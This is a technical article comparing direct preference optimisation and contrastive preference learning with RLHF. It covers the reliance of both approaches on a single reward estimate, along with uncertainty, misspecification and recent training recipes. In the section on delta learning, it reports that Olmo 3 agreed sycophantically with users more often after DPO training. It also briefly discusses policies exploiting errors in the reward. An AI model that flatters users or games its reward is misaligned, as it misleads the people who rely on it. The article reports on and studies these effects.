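# Training directly on preferences without a reward model, and its reliance on a single estimate of reward

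## Learning from comparisons and what a single reward estimate leaves out

Direct preference methods train an AI model on human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one", without first building a separate model that scores responses. The best known are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use on language models, and contrastive preference learning (CPL), which comes from robot control. Both simplify an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does build the scoring model. Critics object that without a scoring model, users are left with a single estimate of what people want, inside the trained model, where nobody can inspect it, measure its uncertainty or use it to limit risk. Some of this objection also applies to RLHF, and how much depends on how the two procedures use comparisons.

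### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF was developed for goals that people find hard to write down. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists control problems and text summarisation among its early uses, before ChatGPT made the technique famous. RLHF is now one part of "post-training", which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The other parts are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

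The pipeline begins with supervised training, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. The resulting model later serves as the reference model, the starting point that preference training should stay fairly close to. Written demonstrations are expensive. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness also rarely have one correct answer that a person could write out, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey.

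Comparing two answers is easier, so raters do that in the next step. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. A developer cannot tell from this record whether the rater preferred it for the name, the caution or the extra length.

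From many such records developers train an explicit reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. That number is the reward of a response to its prompt. To connect rewards with choices, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the playing strengths of competitors and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If r(a) is the reward of response a, then

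P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that responses have a consistent order, so it cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model describes them all with nine free numbers.

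Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They maximise the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. This is logistic regression on differences between responses.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training is now a policy, a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses with high scores. Without a brake, the policy tends to drift towards responses that the reward model scores too generously. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

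average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two coincide. This objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / beta).

A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model. A small beta turns modest reward gaps into near-certain choices.

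### What "reward-free" means

Researchers often call direct methods reward-free, which is misleading because DPO still uses a reward implicitly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) describes training a policy "without explicitly learning a reward function", but the solution above can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. Given a policy and its reference model, anyone can compute the reward for which that policy would be the best one, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits the policy with a single supervised loss, without training a separate reward model.

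*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) presents an early method for control tasks that scores a policy by how much closer it is to the behaviour people preferred than to the behaviour they rejected. The researchers had found that reward models trained on preferences often failed to capture the underlying reward, so they learned directly from the preference labels in the data.

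DPO is closely related to RLHF. *reward in rlhf* (2024), a technical blog post, derives the gradient that each method applies to the reward and shows that the two are identical if both methods start from the same place and can represent the same reward functions. These conditions matter in practice. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small problem in which DPO returns the reference policy unchanged while RLHF finds a better one, and another in which DPO does better. The gap comes from what each model can represent, but both methods still choose their reward by maximum likelihood.

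Maximum likelihood returns a point estimate, a single best-fitting value that doesn't show how far it may be from the truth. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, describe ordinary reward-model training as yielding "only a point estimate". *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) describes the same limitation in the classic Bradley-Terry model, which is decades older than language models.

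### Seven wins in ten

A single reward estimate leaves out how much data supports it. Suppose raters compare responses a and b ten times and choose a seven times. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847. If beta is 1 and the reference model gives a and b probability 0.5 each, RLHF produces a policy that picks a 70% of the time, since exp(0.847) makes a 2.33 times as likely as b. DPO reaches the same policy without fitting a separate reward model. If raters instead make 1,000 comparisons and choose a 700 times, the gap is still 0.847 and the policy still picks a 70% of the time.

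The evidence behind the two policies differs greatly. Each comparison contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 units of Fisher information about the gap, and the standard error of the gap is one divided by the square root of the total information.

| | 7 wins in 10 | 700 wins in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward gap | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Share of a under the fitted policy | 70% | 70% |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.69 | 0.069 |
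| 95% interval for the gap | −0.51 to 2.20 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| Share of a at the lower end of the interval | 38% | 67% |

A thousand comparisons are enough to rule out that people prefer b, but ten are not. The likelihood function reflects this difference because its peak is much sharper for the larger sample. Maximum likelihood keeps only the peak's position, so a user cannot recover its sharpness from either finished policy.

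The last row of the table shows pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious lower estimate of reward instead of the best guess. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) motivates pessimism with a choice between two actions. The first has a slightly higher estimated reward but a much larger uncertainty. RLHF and DPO both favour it, although the second is the more reasonable choice. In the table, b is the safe alternative, so pessimism moves the policy away from a.

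Estimating uncertainty doesn't determine how cautious a policy will be. Liu and colleagues write the general recipe as the estimated reward minus a multiple of an uncertainty score, and someone has to choose the multiple. For rewards with a bell-shaped distribution, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a default penalty equal to the variance divided by twice beta. If all the uncertainty in the example is about a, this penalty lowers a's share from 70% to about 65% after ten comparisons and barely changes it after a thousand. Another derivation in the same paper adds that amount instead of subtracting it, which favours uncertain responses.

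A smaller beta makes the policy more sensitive to the estimated reward gap. At beta = 0.1, the best guess of 0.847 gives a policy that picks a more than 99.9% of the time, whether it comes from ten comparisons or a thousand. The lower end of the interval gives a policy that picks a 99.9% of the time after a thousand comparisons, but less than 1% of the time after ten. The problem is worse with very little data. If a wins three comparisons out of three, no finite gap fits best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. An unrestricted fit would push the policy towards choosing a every time.

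Real datasets rarely repeat the same pair of responses a thousand times. A reward model pools evidence across prompts through the features that different responses share, so the effective number of comparisons behind a given reward is hard to count. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes error bars much harder to obtain than in a tournament with a fixed list of players, and they consider finding valid methods for the general case a largely open problem.

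### Three kinds of uncertainty

The standard error in the example measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the reward that comes from having too little data and would shrink with more. A hundred times as many comparisons made the standard error ten times smaller.

Collecting more comparisons does not remove disagreement between raters. In the larger sample, 300 judgements went to b, and another 100,000 comparisons would leave b's share near 30%. Every rater might find the choice fairly close and pick b three times in ten, or 70% of raters might always choose a and 30% always choose b. The fitted gap is 0.847 in both cases, though a hospital or a regulator might treat them very differently. Liu and colleagues describe richer models that give each rater a reliability factor, or give each group its own reward. These models raise the question of whose preferences the reward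 should represent, which more data cannot answer. Ordinary labels also omit the strength of a judgement. As Hahami and colleagues note, preferences held with 51% and 99% confidence produce the same label.

Outcome risk is the chance and severity of bad results when people use the policy, and it exists even when the reward is known perfectly. A policy that earns a reward of 1 every time has the same average reward as one that earns 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and −98 in the remaining case. Apart from the KL penalty, RLHF's objective ranks the two equally, and collecting more comparisons would not change that.

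The literature often conflates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, with disagreement among raters. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, attribute uncertainty to scarce data, because some trajectories (recorded sequences of behaviour) rank highly after only a few comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper with a very similar method, attributes uncertainty to the raters' diverse backgrounds. Both papers nevertheless use the same remedy, which is to learn a distribution of rewards and train a risk-sensitive policy on it.

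An illustration in Xu and colleagues' paper also involves outcome risk. On a simple map, one policy takes a short route and behaves more variably, perhaps because the environment is unpredictable. Each of its many trajectories receives fewer comparisons, so their rewards are less certain, and the risk-averse policy takes a longer, more reliable route. More labels would remove the uncertainty about the rewards but would not make the environment more predictable.

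*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that represent epistemic uncertainty separately from label noise (aleatoric uncertainty).

### What safety-critical users may want

Reward curation means inspecting, testing, correcting, filtering or combining a learned reward, before or after training a policy on it. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a recent tool for inspection, is a model that proposes explanations for a reward model's scores. Its developers test these explanations with counterfactual changes, reward those that match how the scores respond, and train the explainer with DPO.

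Correction can also begin with the labels, as Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They build a simulator from recordings of a car-racing game. A person drives in it for a few minutes, then watches pairs of clips and gives a preference and a reason for each pair. With the weights the paper suggests, a preference based on safety, such as avoiding the grass, counts as 1, and one based on an ordinary reason counts as 0.75. The team trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to plan each manoeuvre. In tests with real users, using the reasons improved the aspects of safety that users had named, but sometimes made performance or other aspects of safety worse.

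This case is only a limited argument for explicit reward models, because earlier work had used such reasons to optimise a policy directly. Better labels can therefore help with or without a separate reward model. The separate model's advantage is that a planner can query it at every step and an engineer can test it before the car moves.

With uncertainty estimates, users would know when to trust the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the reward as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and warns that maximising its average is not enough when the variance is large. In its example, a model that manages a communications network considers a routing change that the operators may or may not approve. The right behaviour may be to explain the trade-off and ask, which a system can only do if it represents its uncertainty about the reward.

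Risk minimisation concerns the worst results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) recommends that developers who train medical systems on preferences look beyond average reward and check for premature commitment to a diagnosis, unsupported escalation and poor performance in uncommon cases with serious consequences. Developers can, for example, train a system to optimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Curation and error bars can support this work but not replace it, because even a perfectly inspected and precisely measured reward still allows the policy that scores −98 once in a hundred cases.

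### The critics' charge and the first reply

Xu and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model ignores how little evidence there may be, and that the resulting policies tend to be risk-neutral, taking no extra care in situations that people have rarely examined. They write that methods that skip the reward model, including CPL, "similarly neglect the uncertainty". Their criticism therefore applies to the fitting procedure that both approaches share.

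The first defence of direct methods is that standard reward models also output only one number for each response. Hahami and colleagues state that such models provide no principled measure of uncertainty. Barla and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO both maximise the fitted reward "blindly", as if it were a perfect copy of the true one. Similarly, *reward in rlhf* suggests that only conservatism, through estimates of reward uncertainty, will prevent policies from exploiting errors in the reward. This defence rebuts the claim that DPO gave up error bars which RLHF had, and the 7-in-10 example gives the same result under both methods.

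The argument is weaker against the claim that error bars are easier to add to a separate reward model. Cercola and colleagues add them after training with a Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty from how sharply the likelihood peaks around the fitted parameters, information that the point estimate discards. Applying this to every parameter of a language model would take an impossible amount of memory, so they apply it only to the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters. The final layer of a policy built on the same small language model has a comparable number of weights for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary.

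Refitting on resampled data is another option when each fit takes little compute. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) obtains 95% intervals for Bradley-Terry ratings of language models by refitting them 200 times. According to the paper, the intervals cover only the stored comparisons, not the variation from new responses or training runs. Training a policy 200 times would take far more compute than refitting a table of ratings.

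Even for explicit reward models, it is unclear whether uncertainty estimates improve the final policy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that add uncertainty estimates to reward models, evaluates the estimates but not the policies trained on them.

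## Direct preference optimisation for language models

The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code and follows entirely from the objective that RLHF maximises. Its derivation shows that DPO still relies on a single estimate of reward, which the language model itself represents implicitly, without a separate reward model.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the reference model's probability for the same response. The KL penalty is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. For any one prompt, RLHF therefore maximises the average of

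r(x, y) − beta × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Dividing by −beta turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/beta. The next step introduces the partition function,

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta).

Dividing each term of this sum by Z(x) makes the terms add up to 1, which gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x).

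The quantity to minimise, written in terms of π*, is KL(π, π*) − log Z(x). The policy π appears only in the KL term, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO but could do little with it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

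r(x, y) = beta × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + beta × log Z(x).

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term beta × log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer one response to another now depends only on the policy and the reference model. Replacing π* with the policy in training, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice, gives the DPO loss for a pair:

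−log σ(beta × log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − beta × log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward. A training step needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model, and each is a sum over the response's tokens. Developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, and Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use. DPO needs no new responses during training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it also needs no critic, the extra network that PPO trains to estimate future reward. The same algebra works for rankings of several responses, and CPL extends the approach to sequences of actions.

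In the earlier example of seven wins in ten, the fitted policy picks a 70% of the time. The implicit reward is therefore log(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 for a and log(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for b. Their difference is the fitted reward gap of 0.85.

### What a training step does

For each pair, a training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the step is proportional to

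beta × σ(implicit reward of loser − implicit reward of winner).

At the start the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and the σ term, which acts as a weight, is 0.5 for every pair. If the winner later leads by 3, the weight falls to 0.05. If the loser leads by 3, it rises to 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. (The appendix of their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would concentrate training on the pairs already in the right order. The main text has it right.)

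The weight depends on how far the implicit reward disagrees with a label, but not on how much evidence there is. If the current gap between a and b is g, the seven labels preferring a over b push the gap up with a total strength of 7 × σ(−g), and the three preferring b over a push it down with 3 × σ(g). The two balance when σ(g) = 0.7. With 700 and 300 labels, both are a hundred times stronger, so they balance at the same gap.

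### Rewards that lead to the same policy

Two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, one might score every response to one prompt 5 points higher than the other does, and every response to another prompt 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all members of a class predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. They also prove that each class contains exactly one reward of the form beta × log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Subtracting beta × log Z(x) from any other member gives this reward. DPO uses this form, so it can still represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows.

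The choice does affect what the scores mean. Suppose beta is 1 and two prompts each have a good response with a true reward of 2 and a bad one with a true reward of 0. The reference model gives the good response 90% of the time for one prompt and 10% of the time for the other. After ideal training, the implicit rewards are as follows.

| | Good response | Bad response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model already picks the good response 90% of the time | 0.09 | −1.91 | 2 |
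| Reference model picks the good response 10% of the time | 1.51 | −0.49 | 2 |

The gap is correct for both prompts, but the good response scores far higher where the reference model rarely gave it. This is because the implicit reward measures how much the policy has raised or lowered a response's probability, not how good the response is in absolute terms. Users can therefore compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. A hospital could not, for example, have a chatbot refer a question to a doctor whenever its answer scores below 0.5, because that rule would treat these two equally good answers differently.

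An explicit reward model trained only on comparisons within a prompt has the same limit as DPO, because those comparisons contain no information about the shift between prompts. RLHF developers have often normalised rewards to average zero, which is another arbitrary choice. They would need other data, such as absolute ratings, to compare answers to different prompts.

### Where the point estimate sits

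Minimising the DPO loss is maximum likelihood estimation, so it gives a point estimate of the reward, just as ordinary reward-model training does. In RLHF, however, developers have the fitted reward before they train the policy, so they can first test it, average it with others or lower it where the data are sparse. In DPO, the policy is already the best one for the fitted reward when fitting ends. Developers can compute the implicit reward afterwards, but to get a more cautious policy they have to change the data or the loss, or train again.

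Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO inherits some theoretical guarantees because it fits a Bradley-Terry model. One is consistency, which means that the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, provided that the model can represent the truth and the data meet suitable assumptions. Consistency does not bound the error of an estimate from a finite dataset.

### The experiments of 2023

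Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the sentiment task, a model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which made six pairs per opening. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and picked the better continuation in each pair, so the labels contained no disagreement. Across 22 training runs with different settings, the team measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores.

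That last comparison tests how well each method optimises, not how well it estimates reward. A perfect optimiser with the true reward could not have lost, so PPO must have fallen short of its own objective. The paper's explanation for PPO's instability is that leaving out the log Z(x) term can make the updates noisy, even though it doesn't change the best policy. PPO can learn a value function to compensate, but that function is itself hard to train, and DPO doesn't need one.

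The summarisation task used Reddit posts, human preference labels from earlier research and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With the sampling temperature (randomness) at zero, PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At high temperatures PPO's performance could fall to that of the untrained base model, while DPO's fell much less. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries at a temperature of 0.25 to PPO's at zero 58% of the time. Judgements on this comparison were noisy, with two people agreeing only 65% of the time and GPT-4 agreeing with people 67% of the time.

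The team then had both models summarise news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26%. The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO.

The dialogue experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the test set. It roughly matched or beat a method that needs much more computation, which samples 128 responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO was weak. A publicly available PPO model did not beat the base model at any prompt or temperature tried, so the best-of-128 method served as a rough stand-in for PPO.

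All these results are averages or win rates, so they don't show how either method behaves where comparisons are scarce, or how bad its worst responses are. According to Lambert, several later studies, including some that used the same training data for both methods, found reinforcement learning slightly better than DPO. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO, because it is simple and because the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

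### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The derivation assumed that the policy could be any probability distribution. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it can represent only some distributions. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved results about how DPO behaves in that case.

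Every setting of the model's parameters corresponds to an implicit reward. Together these rewards form a surface within the much larger space of all reward functions. If the true reward lies on the surface (up to the usual shift for each prompt), DPO finds it, given enough data. If it doesn't, the model is misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters is correct. DPO then chooses the reward r on the surface that minimises

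sum over pairs of n × KL(true preference probability, preference probability under r),

where n is the number of times raters compared that pair. When the true reward is on the surface, every KL term can be zero and the counts don't matter. When it isn't, a better fit to some pairs means a worse fit to others, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence. The result then depends on how developers happened to collect the data.

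Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The policy has a single parameter θ. It gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. At θ = 0 it equals the reference model and picks each response a third of the time. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering θ does the opposite.

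The implicit rewards of the best, middle and worst responses are −beta × θ, beta × θ and 0, up to a shared constant. The worst response's reward is therefore always halfway between the other two, and no value of θ puts all three in the right order. Comparisons between the middle and worst responses push θ up, because people prefer the middle one, while comparisons that involve the best response push θ down. If raters mostly compare the middle response with the worst, θ rises and the policy makes the best response less likely.

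The paper proves this for large values of beta, but the example also works when beta is 1. The table assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between middle and worst, 5% for each other pair | 16% | 54% | 30% | 1.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
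| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. More data of the same kind would not help, because the estimate would approach the wrong value as its standard error shrank towards zero. Error bars like those in the 7-in-10 example would therefore not reveal the error. This error is a bias that comes from what the model can represent, not epistemic uncertainty or rater disagreement.

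A developer could still find it by checking the implicit reward one pair at a time. Raters prefer the best response to the middle one 73% of the time, but the fitted reward in the second row of the table predicts 23%. An average over the whole dataset could easily hide this gap because only one comparison in twenty involves that pair.

RLHF avoids the failure because its reward model is separate. That model can score the responses 3, 2 and 1, and reinforcement learning then searches for the best θ given those scores. RLHF is guaranteed to avoid the failure only if the reward model is accurate. A reward model that is too limited would also be misspecified, and the earlier research on the performance gap between the two methods includes a case in which DPO does better for this reason. In DPO, unlike RLHF, any restriction on the policy also restricts the reward it can learn.

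### A repair with auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which relies on another kind of equivalence between rewards. When a policy is limited, many different reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. In the example, as long as the policy stays close to the reference model, only the difference between the rewards of the best and middle responses affects the ideal θ, so adding 1.5 to both rewards doesn't change it.

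AuxDPO adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward and restricts them to changes of this harmless kind. Subtracting 1 from each true reward in the example gives 2, 1 and 0. The policy's contribution can be 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the auxiliary variables can be 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Their sum matches the shifted true rewards exactly, so it fits every comparison, however often raters made it. θ then no longer depends on the comparison counts, and it approaches RLHF's value as beta grows.

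AuxDPO adds two numbers per training pair, one for each response. A penalty keeps them close to the directions that would not affect the policy. The full calculation requires too much computation for large models, so AuxDPO applies the penalty approximately within each batch of data.

They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP, on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training either on similar questions or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

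| Method | Trained on similar questions | Trained on general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

The difference is largest when the test questions are unlike the training data. After training on general preferences, DPO lowered accuracy in law from 27.3% to 23.6% and in history from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised both. On a related measure, whether the model gives the correct response a higher score than the wrong one, AuxDPO came first in most comparisons. IPO narrowly beat it in one comparison, which used a 1-billion-parameter model.

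In further tests the team trained only part of each model, and AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when very few parameters could change, as the theory predicts. These experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so the claim that AuxDPO matches it on real language models is still only theoretical. AuxDPO also returns a point estimate, which should be less biased but has no error bars.

### DPO in recent training recipes

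DPO spread slowly at first because developers had to discover that it needs unusually low learning rates. Lambert dates its breakthrough to Zephyr-β in October 2023, and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that later used DPO or a variant. Most of the popular datasets for this kind of training are now synthetic, meaning that an AI model chose between the responses instead of a person.

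Many of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are trained differently. Lambert describes MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5 as products of supervised training, extensive reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a single final model is trained on the outputs of several specialist models. He mentions no DPO stage for any of them. The developers of leading closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not published full details, so outsiders don't know how much they use DPO.

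Two recent families of smaller models use DPO in quite different ways. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral.

| Model | Stage at which DPO comes | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | After supervised training, before reinforcement learning | A stronger model's response always beats a weaker model's |
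| Olmo 3 Instruct | After supervised training, before reinforcement learning | About half from the same rule, about half from an AI judge |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | Last, after supervised training | A reward model ranks new responses |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Last, after reinforcement learning | A reward model ranks new responses |

For Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 preference pairs without any human rater, AI judge or reward model. They always took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This approach is called delta learning because it assumes that the difference between the responses matters more than the quality of either. Further supervised training on Qwen3 32B's responses had made their model worse, but training on the same kind of responses paired with poor ones improved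 it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on a coding test from 67.8 to 75.1. It slightly lowered scores on another mathematics test and two instruction-following tests, but all three recovered during reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the developers of SmolLM3, another small open model, independently arrived at the same pairing.

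Delta learning may not work as well on other models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), researchers used the same two Qwen models to make preference pairs for OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller model. Training on these pairs changed its average benchmark score by less than one percentage point.

With such pairs, the implicit reward estimates how much more a response resembles one model's output than another's, rather than what people want, and any consistent difference between the two models' outputs can become part of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a possible example. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning.

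The training data for that stage combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser from a pool of 23 models' responses, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophancy than training only on the delta-learning pairs. The training method was the same, so the choice of labels affected sycophancy. Since the delta-learning pairs involved no scoring model, developers had no reward to test for sycophancy before training and could only examine the pairs or the finished policy.

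Mistral's online version of DPO brings back a separate reward model. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and the reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer each one. Mistral adjusts these probabilities to improve their calibration and automatically counts a response that repeats itself endlessly as the loser. Mistral reports that online training matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. With a separate reward model, developers can inspect or correct it before the policy learns from it. Critics of direct methods say this is the main advantage DPO gives up.

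The reward model's probabilities also replace the usual winner and loser labels. If the model gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, the standard loss with this soft label is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is 0.85, so training on a single pair no longer pushes the gap towards infinity. Soft labels record how strong a preference is, but not how reliable the reward model's estimate is.

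## Contrastive preference learning for robot control

DPO treats a language model's whole response as one action. A robot makes many small decisions, and each movement changes the situation it faces next. Raters compare short clips of its behaviour, which often start and end in different places. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a way to train on these comparisons without a reward model.

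### Why the DPO derivation fails for sequences

Researchers usually describe a control task as a series of states. In each state s, the policy picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′, perhaps partly at random. A discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. CPL adds to the reward an entropy bonus that is larger when the policy's choices are more varied. The parameter alpha sets the size of this bonus, much as beta sets the strength of the KL penalty in DPO. The value V*(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards and bonuses under the best policy π* from state s onwards.

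As in DPO, algebra gives the reward in terms of its best policy. A result in Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, leads to

r(s, a) = alpha × log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − γ × average of V*(s′).

The value V*(s) corresponds to beta × log Z(x), which cancels in DPO. Over a clip, the values of the middle states cancel, apart from the effects of chance, but those of the first and last states remain. These remaining values differ between clips that start or end in different states, and the policy alone doesn't determine them. CPL avoids this problem by changing the assumption about what raters compare.

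### Judging clips by reward or by regret

Most RLHF research assumes that raters compare the total reward earned in each clip. Hejna and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. A robot earns a reward of 1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else. In one clip it moves towards the goal without reaching it, and in the other it moves away. Both totals are zero, so under this assumption raters would choose each clip half the time.

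Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret rather than total reward. Regret measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a regret of 0, because no other actions would have been better. A clip of two steps away has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to return. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the regret model predicts that raters prefer the first σ(4) = 98% of the time.

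The two assumptions can also imply different preferences when safety is at stake. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape is penalized and the crash has not happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

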